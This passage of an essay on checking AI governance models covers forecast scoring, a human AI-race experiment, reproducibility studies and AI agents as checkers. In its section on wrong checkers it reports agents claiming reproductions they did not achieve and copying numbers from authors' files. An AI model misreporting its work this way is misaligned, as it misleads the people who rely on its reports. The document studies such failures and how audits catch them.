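Fitting past data is weaker evidence for a model than predicting data nobody had yet, because the modeller could adjust the model until it fitted. This can happen without dishonesty, because when a modeller tries many versions and keeps the one that fits best, its fit is partly luck.

Syed and Yasaei wanted a cutoff for silencing alarms in their software that would keep genuine alarms to at most 5% of those silenced. In each of 15 runs, they chose a cutoff using one part of the data and tested it on another. A naive method found a cutoff in all 15 runs, but only five stayed within the 5% limit on the other data. A stricter method, which adjusted for having tried 59 cutoffs, found one in 14 runs, and all 14 stayed within the limit. The stricter method silenced 57% of false alarms, compared with 83% for the naive method.

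Forecasters have no future data to hold out, so they have to publish a dated prediction and wait for the outcome, with some proof of the date. Singh withdrew one claim to have registered a decision rule in advance because the rule was added to the project's records 2.9 hours after the relevant runs finished. The dates of Singh's other registrations are supported only by the project's own records, and an outside archive would be better.

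For forecasts that give probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The original AI 2027 timelines model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave about 30%:

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
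|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If you believe the probability is q but announce r, your expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when r equals q, so you do best by announcing what you believe. But a single event is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose the right probability for many similar questions is 30%, one forecaster always gives 30%, and another always gives 55%. The first will score better by 0.0625 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.23. It takes more than fifty independent questions before the average lead is twice its standard error. Most AI forecasts that name a date depend on the same few trends, so fifty independent ones are hard to find.

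AI 2027 itself is a story that gives no probabilities for most of its details. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on track.

One way to calculate such a pace is to divide the actual improvement by the predicted one. If a test score rises from 60 to 80 in a year in the story but actually reaches 73, the pace is 13/20, or 65%. The grader then has to combine several of these paces. For example, four invented measures with paces of 120%, 90%, 30% and 20% have a mean of 65% and a median of 60%. If the grader left out the last one because its test turned out to be flawed, the mean would rise to 80%.

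These choices affect the date that readers care about. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and has the superhuman coder arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the pace, 23 months become 35, which means March 2028. At 80% it would be about September 2027, and at 60% about June 2028. (Stretching the whole story evenly is itself an assumption, since progress in the story speeds up.)

Qualitative predictions leave even more to the grader's judgment. People can disagree about whether AI agents are "useful but unreliable" at the end of a year. Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, and a verdict of 65% isn't flattering. But good faith isn't enough, because the project's leaders had earlier compared new AI models with a published curve that didn't come from their own model. Publishing the grading rules with the forecast and letting someone else apply them would help.

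### People in an AI race

Models of an AI race rarely make predictions that anyone can test on real companies, so an experiment with people is the nearest source of new data. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, reports such an experiment. Han co-wrote both this paper and the original race model.

The researchers paid online participants to play in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. These are the race model's example payoffs. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The researchers wrote ten in the instructions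 because of an arithmetic error they found only later. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

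The race model's reasoning gives a prediction for each group. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe earn 50 + 9 = 59 units each, and two who are always unsafe earn 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. Two safe players therefore earn more than two unsafe ones when p is above 0.13. When the two types meet, the safe player earns 5.4 and the unsafe one earns 121.6 × (1 − p). Under the same imitation rule as before, safety should spread when 59 + 5.4 > (121.6 + 68) × (1 − p), or p > 0.66.

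| Maximum risk | Prediction if players are always safe or always unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe spreads and is better for both | 64.0% |
| 60% | Unsafe spreads, though safety would be better for both | 55.8% |
| 90% | Safe spreads | 56.4% |

The researchers had registered the prediction that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but players weren't. Having too few players doesn't fully explain this result, because the spread of the results puts the true difference between the two groups probably within about six percentage points either way, which rules out anything like a general switch to safety. The data also didn't support the registered prediction that people's attitudes to risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, would influence how often they played Unsafe.

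The experiment doesn't test the imitation process. The model describes where a population ends up after a lot of copying, while each participant played a single race against a stranger. A defender of the theory can therefore fairly reply that imitation takes time.

The paper's evolutionary model matches the broad pattern, but the researchers chose its settings after seeing the results. In the best fit, people hardly respond to payoffs. Someone who sees another strategy earning 10 units more has a 52.5% chance of adopting it, compared with near certainty at the paper's reference setting.

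One of the model's predictions did come before the data. After the first results, the researchers updated the model, which then predicted a clearer difference at lower risk, and they added the 10% group to test this. The group averages show that unsafe play was more common there, although a chart caption states the reverse. The corrected p-values for the group averages above are just under 0.05, but the test treats the two players in a pair as independent, and their choices were correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, a p-value of 0.049 would rise to about 0.10. The regressions that allow for pairs and for players' backgrounds show no significant difference between the groups. The 10% group also played in different months from the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

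The better-supported finding is that players respond to their rivals, though the researchers hadn't planned the analyses behind it. In a simple version of the regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The size of the effect is uncertain. For players who had just been safe themselves, the main method gives a factor of 1.9, while the registered method, which allows each pair its own baseline, gives 1.3 with a p-value of 0.057. Both estimates are in the same direction and support including conditional strategies in race models.

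The claim in the paper's title is shakier. The effect of falling behind depends on what happened in the previous round, as one can calculate by adding up the coefficients of the fullest regression:

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further behind on the odds of playing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both safe | × 1.34 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | × 1.08 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | × 0.84 |
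| Both unsafe | × 0.81 |

Falling behind goes with more Unsafe play mainly after a round in which both players were safe. The p-value for that case is 0.048, but it rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate has the opposite sign. This may be partly because habitually unsafe players move faster and so tend to be ahead, which would hide some of the pressure on players who are behind. A policy based on helping players who are behind would need stronger evidence.

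Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the higher pay for Unsafe.

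## How often do checks fail, and who finds the errors?

Nobody seems to have published how often AI governance models fail checks. The rate can't be estimated from the errors described so far, because people mostly write about the checks that found errors. The nearest measured rates come from AI research and social science, and they depend heavily on what the checkers counted as a success.

### Rates from neighbouring fields

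Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, started with 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They set aside eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. Where they found both code and data, they ran the original code, filling in any missing parts. Where they found only data, they re-implemented the method.

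| What the authors had shared | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The paper's main success rates, 86% with code and data and 33% with data only, include partial successes. With so few papers, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 42% to nearly 100% for the first rate and from 12% to 62% for the second. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. The evidence is stronger for full successes, which were 5 of 7 papers with code and data and 1 of 15 with data only. Under the same assumption, a gap at least that large would turn up only about 0.4% of the time. Authors who share code may also be more careful, so the code may not explain the whole gap.

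"Reproduced" is a weaker verdict here than it sounds. The team passed an experiment if it led to the same conclusion, even with different numbers, and passed a paper if every experiment they completed passed. For one "reproduced" paper, they completed one experiment out of ten. Another paper counts as partly reproduced although about one of its 68 experiments matched, seven failed and the team did not finish the rest. The failures are also ambiguous, because the team ran out of time on 12 of the 22 papers.

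Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that badly documented code did little harm. All four papers with unspecified random seeds were among the successes. But a checker can usually notice a missing seed only when there is code to read, and most attempts with code succeeded anyway. Data problems were more serious. In five cases, the dataset named in the paper differed from the version online, and all five attempts failed.

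They also cite earlier studies with very different rates. Edward Raff re-implemented 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as reproduced if about three quarters of its claims held up. Three other teams ran code that authors had shared, and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies they selected. The 25% comes from eight papers on language processing. The published success rates for papers with shared code therefore range from 25% to 86%, and a rate quoted without its definition is not very informative.

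These rates apply only partly to governance models. The AI 2027 forecast is a short program that needs no special hardware, so it should be easier to rerun than most AI experiments. The studies also mainly measured whether someone could reproduce a result. Rerunning the AI 2027 code would have reproduced its results without revealing the errors that titotal found. For errors like those, a more useful rate is how often checkers who look for mistakes find them.

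### People and ChatGPT in 2024

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), which PNAS has accepted, reports a randomised trial comparing three kinds of team. The trial assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves.

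Each team had seven hours with a paper from a leading social-science journal. They had to reproduce a few results by running the authors' code, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two further tests of the result. The organisers used 12 papers with coding errors that they had already found but not made public. They called an error major if it could affect the claim under test.

| Average result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
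|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Three of the organisers had reproduced all the selected results beforehand, with only small adjustments such as changing file paths. The first row therefore measures how well the checkers did rather than whether the results can be reproduced. Two of the 33 human-only teams failed to get results the organisers had reproduced, so one failed attempt, even by trained researchers, doesn't show that a paper is wrong.

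Finding errors was much harder than rerunning code. The average team missed about 85% of the known errors. The trial's regression implies that human-only teams missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. If each human-only team had an independent 22% chance of spotting any error, it would take three teams to find half the errors and ten to find 90%. In practice it would probably take more teams, because some errors are harder to spot than others.

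A clean report from one team is therefore weak evidence. If you think there is a 50% chance that a model contains a particular error, and a team that misses 78% of errors doesn't find it, the chance falls only to 44%.

The gap in major errors between human-only and AI-assisted teams is large but not very secure. A simple comparison gives a p-value of 0.049, and a regression that adjusts for the event, the software and the team's experience gives 0.006. Much of the gap comes from human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that people working without AI may have tried harder. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said ChatGPT had sped them up, though on average they took 11 minutes longer to reproduce the results. (That difference could easily be chance.)

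The 37% for AI-led teams is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, and the researchers call it a lower bound. It also reflects the tools of the time. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that OpenAI's newer reasoning model o1-preview was available at the later events but was of little use to these teams because it couldn't process files.

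### Agents in 2026

AI agents can now install software, run programs and fix errors for hours without help. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models score near the maximum on an older test in which agents rerun the code of papers already known to be reproducible. Its own benchmark, also called RECLAIM, is harder because it includes papers whose authors released only some of their materials, or no code at all.

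RECLAIM uses 100 papers from the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one number in advance, along with a tolerance and a limit on computing time. The number comes from the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the paper's main claim. For one paper, the agent had to run an experiment itself and get an accuracy of 79.42%, within the tolerance, on a particular image test.

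| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Four agents tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 runs succeeded. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these results don't show what the strongest agents of 2026 can do.

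These results also don't show how many of the papers are wrong. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but still got a result outside the tolerance. The cause could be a mistake by the agent, a different random seed, different hardware or an error in the paper, and nobody ran the same experiments by hand for comparison. Repeating a few of these runs with new seeds would at least show how often chance alone puts a faithful rerun outside the tolerance.

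Most failed runs did not run out of resources, and on average they used 29% of their computing allowance. In 63 of the 400 runs, the main failure was that the agent wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. This failure is easy to avoid when re-implementing a governance model. For example, someone re-implementing the AI race model could confirm that two safe developers earn 51 per round before simulating a population of 100.

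An AI classifier found released code for about 77% of 687 machine-learning papers from the same conference, though people checked its results only for the papers being considered for the benchmark. That is roughly twice the 37% in the survey of scaling-law papers described earlier. It is unknown which figure is closer to the rate among governance modellers.

### Ten papers and 1,755 analyses

An agent that can rerun an analysis can also change it, so agents can carry out the multiverse analyses mentioned earlier. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had agents do this for ten papers from a leading management journal. The agents first had to reproduce the original result, and each later stage had its own condition for going on:

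1. One agent writes down the headline claim and the numbers to match, and a person reviews these. Another agent reproduces the numbers. The process stops unless the main estimates are within 15% of their targets.
2. The next agent lists the choices that the researchers faced, such as which observations to include and how to measure the outcome. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A separate agent grades each option as valid, questionable or invalid, with a reason. It also chooses the significance test before any new estimates exist. A script checks that every option has a grade.
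4. Another agent writes a program that runs the selected combinations, and a different agent reviews it. Nobody may use the results while a blocking fault, meaning one that makes them untrustworthy, remains open.
5. Scripts generate every number in the final report, so that no agent copies a figure by hand.

The 15% tolerance is loose. An estimate 2.2 standard errors from zero has a p-value of 0.028. If the estimate shrank by 15% and its standard error stayed the same, the p-value would be 0.061, so a reproduction could count as successful even if the paper's main finding was no longer significant at the 5% level. Gao and Xiao allowed this much because the agents had to translate most of the programs from Stata into Python or R. The agents never needed that much room, because the differences were due to rounding or were at most about 0.04%.

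All ten papers passed, but this isn't a success rate for the journal, because Gao and Xiao chose only papers with enough material to reproduce the main estimate. For three papers, the agents had to match the output of the original analysis on the shared data instead of a published table or log. A match there shows that the agents followed the analysis, but it is weaker evidence about the printed table.

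The reviewing agents recorded five blocking and 41 major faults in the other agents' work, between four and five per paper. The agents fixed each fault or rebutted it in writing before anyone reported results. Most were ordinary programming problems, but some would have produced numbers that looked plausible. For example, one agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomisation test.

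In another case, a correction changed the conclusion. The paper estimated how much behaviour jumped on the date a policy changed. To test whether the jump could be due to chance, an agent also measured jumps at 172 false dates. Many of these were so close to the real date that their data included the real change, which made the false jumps look larger. The test gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.12. After the reviewing agent had the false dates moved further away, the p-values fell to 0.035 and 0.006.

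These faults turned up before any person reviewed the same work, which is a point in favour of the method. But the count of 46 includes only what the reviewing agents found, and they may have missed others. Nobody planted errors to measure how many they would miss. The agents that wrote the programs and those that reviewed them also all ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so the reviewers may have overlooked the same errors as the writers.

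Across the ten papers, the agents ran 1,755 analyses. Gao and Xiao count a finding as surviving an analysis if its direction stays the same and its p-value is below 0.05. For two papers, the findings survived none of the analyses, while the main results of two others survived 67% and 78% of them. Findings generally kept their direction more often than their significance. Five papers also contained an explicit reassurance that was not supported by their own data. One such reassurance was that allowing for correlation among units treated together made no difference. When the agents allowed for it, every main result in that paper lost significance.

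A low survival rate doesn't prove that a paper is wrong, since a real effect may be too small to reach significance in most versions of the analysis. A high rate can also mislead. One paper's finding survived in 91 of 192 analyses, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

The rates also depend on which AI model does the assessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole process on the same papers and agreed with the Claude agents on six of the ten overall verdicts. For one paper it found 46% survival where the Claude agents had found 10%, because it never proposed a control for existing trends that they had included in every analysis. For another it found 38% instead of zero, because it used a different significance test. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that ten papers are too few to estimate how often the method raises a false alarm. Measuring that would require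 a set of studies already known to be sound or unsound.

The method is cheap enough to try on governance models that come with code. Per paper, the median AI usage cost was $56 and the median agent time was about three hours, not counting human oversight. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 per study for reproductions at ten leading economics journals.

### When the checker is wrong

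Checkers can report a reproduction that never happened. In RECLAIM, the agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the final count of successes was 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and got credit for 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and got credit for 27. In nine runs, the main failure was that the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of computing it.

To catch this, Salunkhe and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, trace each reported number to the run that produced it. If the records were inconclusive, the model recalculated the result from the saved outputs. A copied number scored zero. Someone without such a system can change an input, as in code tracing, and see whether the number changes.

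The auditing model makes mistakes too. Three people divided the runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82, where 1 means that both confirmed exactly the same runs. If the people had also confirmed 73 runs, for example, about 60 would have been the same as the model's. Each run had only one human grader, so the study didn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

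False alarms are a problem for every kind of checker. In the 2024 trial, teams reported on average 1.9 real errors and about 0.7 false alarms each, with no clear difference between teams with and without AI.

A checker can object to a correct formula because software altered it when extracting the text. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results with AI-generated proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of them. An early audit had found a condition that seemed to be reversed. The program that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the proof never used that formula, and the revised audit withdrew the objection. The same problem can affect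 governance papers, where a lost minus sign or exponent can reverse a result. Checkers should therefore look at a formula in the original document before objecting to it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish confirmed errors from gaps in the argument, omitted steps that a reader can fill in, and cases where the check didn't go deep enough to decide. By that standard, the mismatch in RAND's growth figures belongs in the last group.

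People who find real errors also make mistakes. titotal, who reviewed the AI 2027 code as an unpaid outsider, had to withdraw one of the criticisms, and the critics of the Chinchilla fit made an arithmetic error. Gundersen and colleagues warn that their own re-implementations may contain bugs. Readers could catch the first two mistakes because the critics had published their reasoning and figures. Gao and Xiao go further and recommend letting the original authors inspect and dispute an assessment before anyone publishes it under the paper's name. Salunkhe and colleagues report that in a 2026 challenge to reproduce papers from another machine-learning conference, the organisers rechecked every claimed refutation themselves.

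Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Before assessing the ten papers, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data and asked how trading volume had changed from 2015 to 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both measures are defensible, and every estimate was statistically significant. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of answers.

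The agents then read the five top-rated reports. Of those who had used dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those who had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the swaps. On other questions, reading the same reports brought many of the agents' answers closer together, but mostly through imitation. Agreement among checkers who have seen each other's answers is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

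## What should be shown before a claim is accepted?

Since authors and checkers both make mistakes, people who act on a model's results should decide beforehand what evidence to ask for. Many AI governance models appear in preprints, blog posts or think-tank reports, which nobody has to check before publication. Economics journals and governments have long had rules for checking models, and many of their requirements would suit governance models too.

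### What existing rules require

The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, covers any paper in the association's journals that contains data analysis, simulations or experiments. Journals, funders and other organisations can choose their own rules from the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines. Grant, Corker and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *TOP 2025*. In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) is guidance for officials on how to check analysis, and the UK Government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025) sets out who is responsible. In the United States, the Information Quality Act of 2000 and the White House budget office's guidelines of 2002 apply to information that federal agencies publish. An executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*,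 added to these rules.

| Rules | Who checks | What they check | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Economic Association | The data editor's team | Whether the code and data give the published results | Authors correct the files or the paper, and the journal's editor may reconsider it |
| TOP 2025 | Someone independent of the researchers, if the organisation requires it | What the researchers shared, whether the results can be obtained again, and whether they reported them selectively | The organisation decides |
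| UK government | An "assurer" independent of the analyst | Whether the analysis is free of errors and suits its purpose | The official who commissioned it can refuse to sign it off, and the department can stop the work |
| US government | The agency, which outsiders can challenge | Whether the information is sound and, for influential results, reproducible | The agency corrects it or rejects the challenge, and the 2025 order adds discipline for staff |

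At the American Economic Review, the data editor checks a paper after an editor has conditionally accepted it. The data editor's team runs the code if it can get the data, software and computing time, and otherwise only reads the code. The authors' instructions must say which program produces which table. This requirement would have revealed that no published program drew the AI 2027 graph. A promise to supply data "upon request" is generally not enough if the authors decide who gets the data.

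According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do almost all the checks. The team has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, although the counts for individual journals add up to 4,425. Most problems lead to repairs rather than rejection. If a rerun gives numbers that might change a paper's conclusions, the paper can go back to its referees, but the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code* notes that this had never happened when the guidance was written.

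TOP can be much weaker, depending on what an organisation chooses. It lists seven practices, such as registering a study and sharing code, and offers three levels of strictness for each. At the lowest level, authors only have to state whether the material is available, so "Our code is not available" would comply (Mellor, 2026, *Announcing a New Resource for Journals and Publishers*). The middle level requires authors to share and cite the material, and the highest level also requires an independent party to certify that they did so properly.

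Grant and colleagues also stress that weak research can be transparent. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) found that more than 85% of published claims were computationally reproducible, but only 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction when the researchers varied the analysis.

The British rules cover a model's intended use as well as its numbers. After modelling errors forced the government to cancel a rail franchise competition in 2012, it ordered a review of its models. The first AQuA Book followed that review. It distinguishes verification, which means checking that the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it suits its intended use. The AI race model could pass verification and still fail validation if an official used its invented payoffs to set a fine.

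The book also describes an assumptions log, which records each assumption's effect and reliability, who made it and who approved it. With such a log, readers of the AI 2027 forecast could have seen at once that its RE-Bench dates were judgements. The rules cover consultants' work for the government, though many of the detailed provisions are recommendations.

Under the American guidelines, agencies should be open enough about influential results for qualified outsiders to reproduce them within an acceptable degree of imprecision. If an agency can't release the data, it has to run especially rigorous robustness checks and disclose which checks it ran. People affected by a mistake can request a correction and appeal if the agency refuses, but in 2006 a federal appeals court held that the Act gives them no legal right to accurate information. Under the 2025 order, agencies must publish the data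 and models behind influential findings, including source code, with exceptions for confidential material. The order also puts a senior appointee in each agency in charge of handling violations.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

None of these rules sets one standard of proof for every claim a model might support. The following minimum seems reasonable for four common kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the authors should show |
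|---|---|---|
| Illustration of a mechanism | Competition can make careful developers take risks | Complete assumptions, a derivation or code that gives the result, and a case in which the effect disappears |
| Ranking of policies | Licensing prevents more accidents than fines | The same order when several inputs change together, and the conditions that reverse it |
| Numerical threshold | Regulate when the risk of disaster exceeds 34% | A rederived formula, measured inputs, an error range and a way to tell which side of the threshold the world is on |
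| Dated forecast | AI will write all code by 2029 | Working code, a comparison with the past, results from rival curves, and a dated prediction with a scoring rule |

The race model by Han and colleagues meets the standard for illustrating a mechanism. Someone who quotes its value of 0.338 to a regulator is making a claim about a threshold, and would need measured payoffs and an estimate of the actual risk to support it. Authors can also understate their claims. If they call a model only illustrative but recommend a specific fine, a checker should judge the paper by the recommendation.

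A ranking can be easier to establish than the numbers behind it. Suppose a simulation runs 1,000 possible futures under each of two policies, and accidents happen in 100 futures with licensing and 120 with fines. With separate random draws, this gap could easily be luck, as in the earlier example of 10% and 12%. But the modeller can use the same draws for both policies, so that each future differs only in the policy. Suppose 95 futures then have an accident under both policies, 5 only under licensing and 25 only under fines. The standard error of the difference is

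√(5 + 25 − (25 − 5)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0054

or 0.54 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for separate draws. The gap is now 3.7 standard errors, although the accident rates themselves are no more precise than before. This shows that licensing is better in the model as it stands. The modeller still has to vary the assumptions.

### Why higher stakes call for more checks

The AQuA Book asks for more assurance when a mistake would have serious effects, when the method is new, or when a decision depends heavily on one analysis. To see roughly why, suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing an error that would lead to a bad decision. In the 2024 trial described earlier, human-only teams found about 22% of known errors. At that rate, one check has a 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% chance of preventing the bad decision. A $5,000 check is then worth paying for if the bad decision would cost more than about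 $114,000.

Each clean report makes an error less likely, so the next check is worth a little less. If the bad decision would cost $1 million, ten checks are worth paying for, but an eleventh is not. This assumes that the teams work independently and that false alarms cost nothing. Ten teams that rerun the same code will all miss the same wrong formula, so some of the money would be better spent on rederiving the formulas or testing the assumptions.

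### Why the tolerance comes before the rerun

Before comparing their result with the published one, checkers should write down how large a difference they will accept, as Salunkhe and colleagues did. Once they have seen the gap, they can find a reason to accept or reject almost any difference. Gao and Xiao fixed their significance tests in advance for much the same reason.

The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for Monte Carlo error but narrow enough that any result within it supports the same conclusion. Suppose a model puts the chance of an accident at 12%, based on 1,000 runs, and a proposed law would apply only above 10%. Two sets of 1,000 runs can differ by 2.8 points through chance alone, but a drop of only 2 points would mean the law no longer applied. No tolerance can meet both requirements with 1,000 runs.

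More runs would solve this, but both the authors and the checker have to do them. If each did 10,000 runs, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.9 points, so a tolerance of 1 point would work. For a replay with the same seed and software, the tolerance can usually be zero.

### How long should policy wait for evidence?

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI researchers to adopt stricter habits from other sciences by publishing their hypotheses and planned tests before an experiment, using larger samples and reporting negative results. They worry that if policymakers can't tell good research from bad, AI companies will have most of the usable information and can steer regulation in their own interest. They also accept that governments will still have to react to events before the science is settled. The paper's examples from economics, medicine and psychology show that unreliable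 research does damage, but not how much damage governments would have done by waiting for better research.

Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should rest on evidence and also help produce it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who test AI models. Some of the evidence a cautious legislator wants may not exist until a law requires someone to collect it.

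*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. The paper doesn't reject evidence, and it proposes 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study the risks of AI.

These three positions are closer than they first look, because all of them want more and better evidence. They differ mainly on what should happen in the meantime. Suppose a rule costs C a year and would prevent harm worth H a year if a risk is real, and the probability that it is real is p. Acting now is better than waiting a year if

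p × H > C, or p > C/H

If a rule costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if the claim is true, 20% confidence in the claim is enough. Requiring 95% would make sense only if the harm were barely larger than the cost. A duty to report accidents usually costs much less than a ban and improves the estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, so it can be reasonable on weaker evidence.

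The formula doesn't account for the difficulty of repealing some rules, which is a reason to wait, or for permanent harms, which are a reason to act sooner. A more awkward problem is that H, the estimate of possible harm, often comes from the disputed model. A modeller who can make H as large as they like can justify any rule, so H needs as much checking as the probability.

### When openness rules exclude studies

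Critics of reproducibility rules fear that governments will use them to throw out inconvenient research. Grant and colleagues acknowledge concerns that the language of open science is misused as a pretext for attacking science. In January 2021, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that gave less weight to certain health studies if outsiders couldn't reanalyse their data. Some of the most important research on air pollution relies on medical records that scientists had promised to keep private. A federal court struck down the rule within weeks because the agency lacked the authority to issue it. The 2025 order revived the worry because a political appointee oversees decisions about whether scientists have broken the rules.

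Supporters of rules that require data to be published argue, fairly, that the public shouldn't have to obey regulations based on data that nobody outside the research team has seen. But outside researchers can also check data that stays confidential. In the late 1990s the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund jointly, gave an outside team access to the confidential data from a major study of air pollution in six cities. The team's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original findings.

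Grant and colleagues answer that nobody should use open science in bad faith, which is true but won't stop people who do. It would help more to apply the same rule to studies on both sides and to offer a confidential check before discounting a study. A study whose data nobody can inspect should be classed as "cannot be checked" rather than wrong. This matters in AI governance because some of the strongest evidence of danger comes from tests that would be unsafe to publish, such as tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon. If only public data counted, officials would have to ignore those tests, along with a company's private tests showing that its model is safe.

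### What a check behind closed doors can certify

Evaluators also keep many ordinary test tasks secret, because AI companies could train their models on published ones. Economists have a similar problem with tax records and private surveys. The American Economic Association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* lets the data editor ask an outsider who already has access to the data to verify the results. The outsider must have had no part in the project and must disclose any conflicts of interest. They get the code from the data editor, follow only the written instructions, and report any help from the authors.

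A checker's access to data can affect the result. The AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* (2023) gives the example of SOEP, a German household survey whose users outside Europe get only a 95% sample. A correct analysis would probably give slightly different numbers on that sample, so the data editor looks for a checker in Europe.

The American Economic Association tells authors to split their files into a public archive, with the code and open data, and a private one with the confidential data. They should then unpack both into an empty folder to check that nothing is missing. The data editor deletes any private data after the check, so the authors have to keep their own archive in case someone raises a question later.

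A closed rerun can show that a particular version of the code, run on a particular dataset, produced the published result. Readers have to trust the checker, and the checker has to trust that the authors handed over the real data. Like any rerun, it can't reveal a mistake in the method.

A checker can learn more about secret test tasks by reading a random sample of them. If 12 of 228 tasks are broken, a checker who reads 30 has an 18% chance of seeing none of the broken ones, and one who reads 60 has a 2% chance. The evaluator can also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole task set before testing, so the checker can later confirm nobody has changed the tasks.

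Evaluators can keep the task text secret and still publish each task's length and each AI model's passes and failures. Outsiders could then refit the success curve, leave out groups of tasks or correct for noise in the task lengths. They would still have to trust the checker that the tasks were fair.

### An audit report for an invented claim

The paper, the audit and all the results below are invented.

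| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
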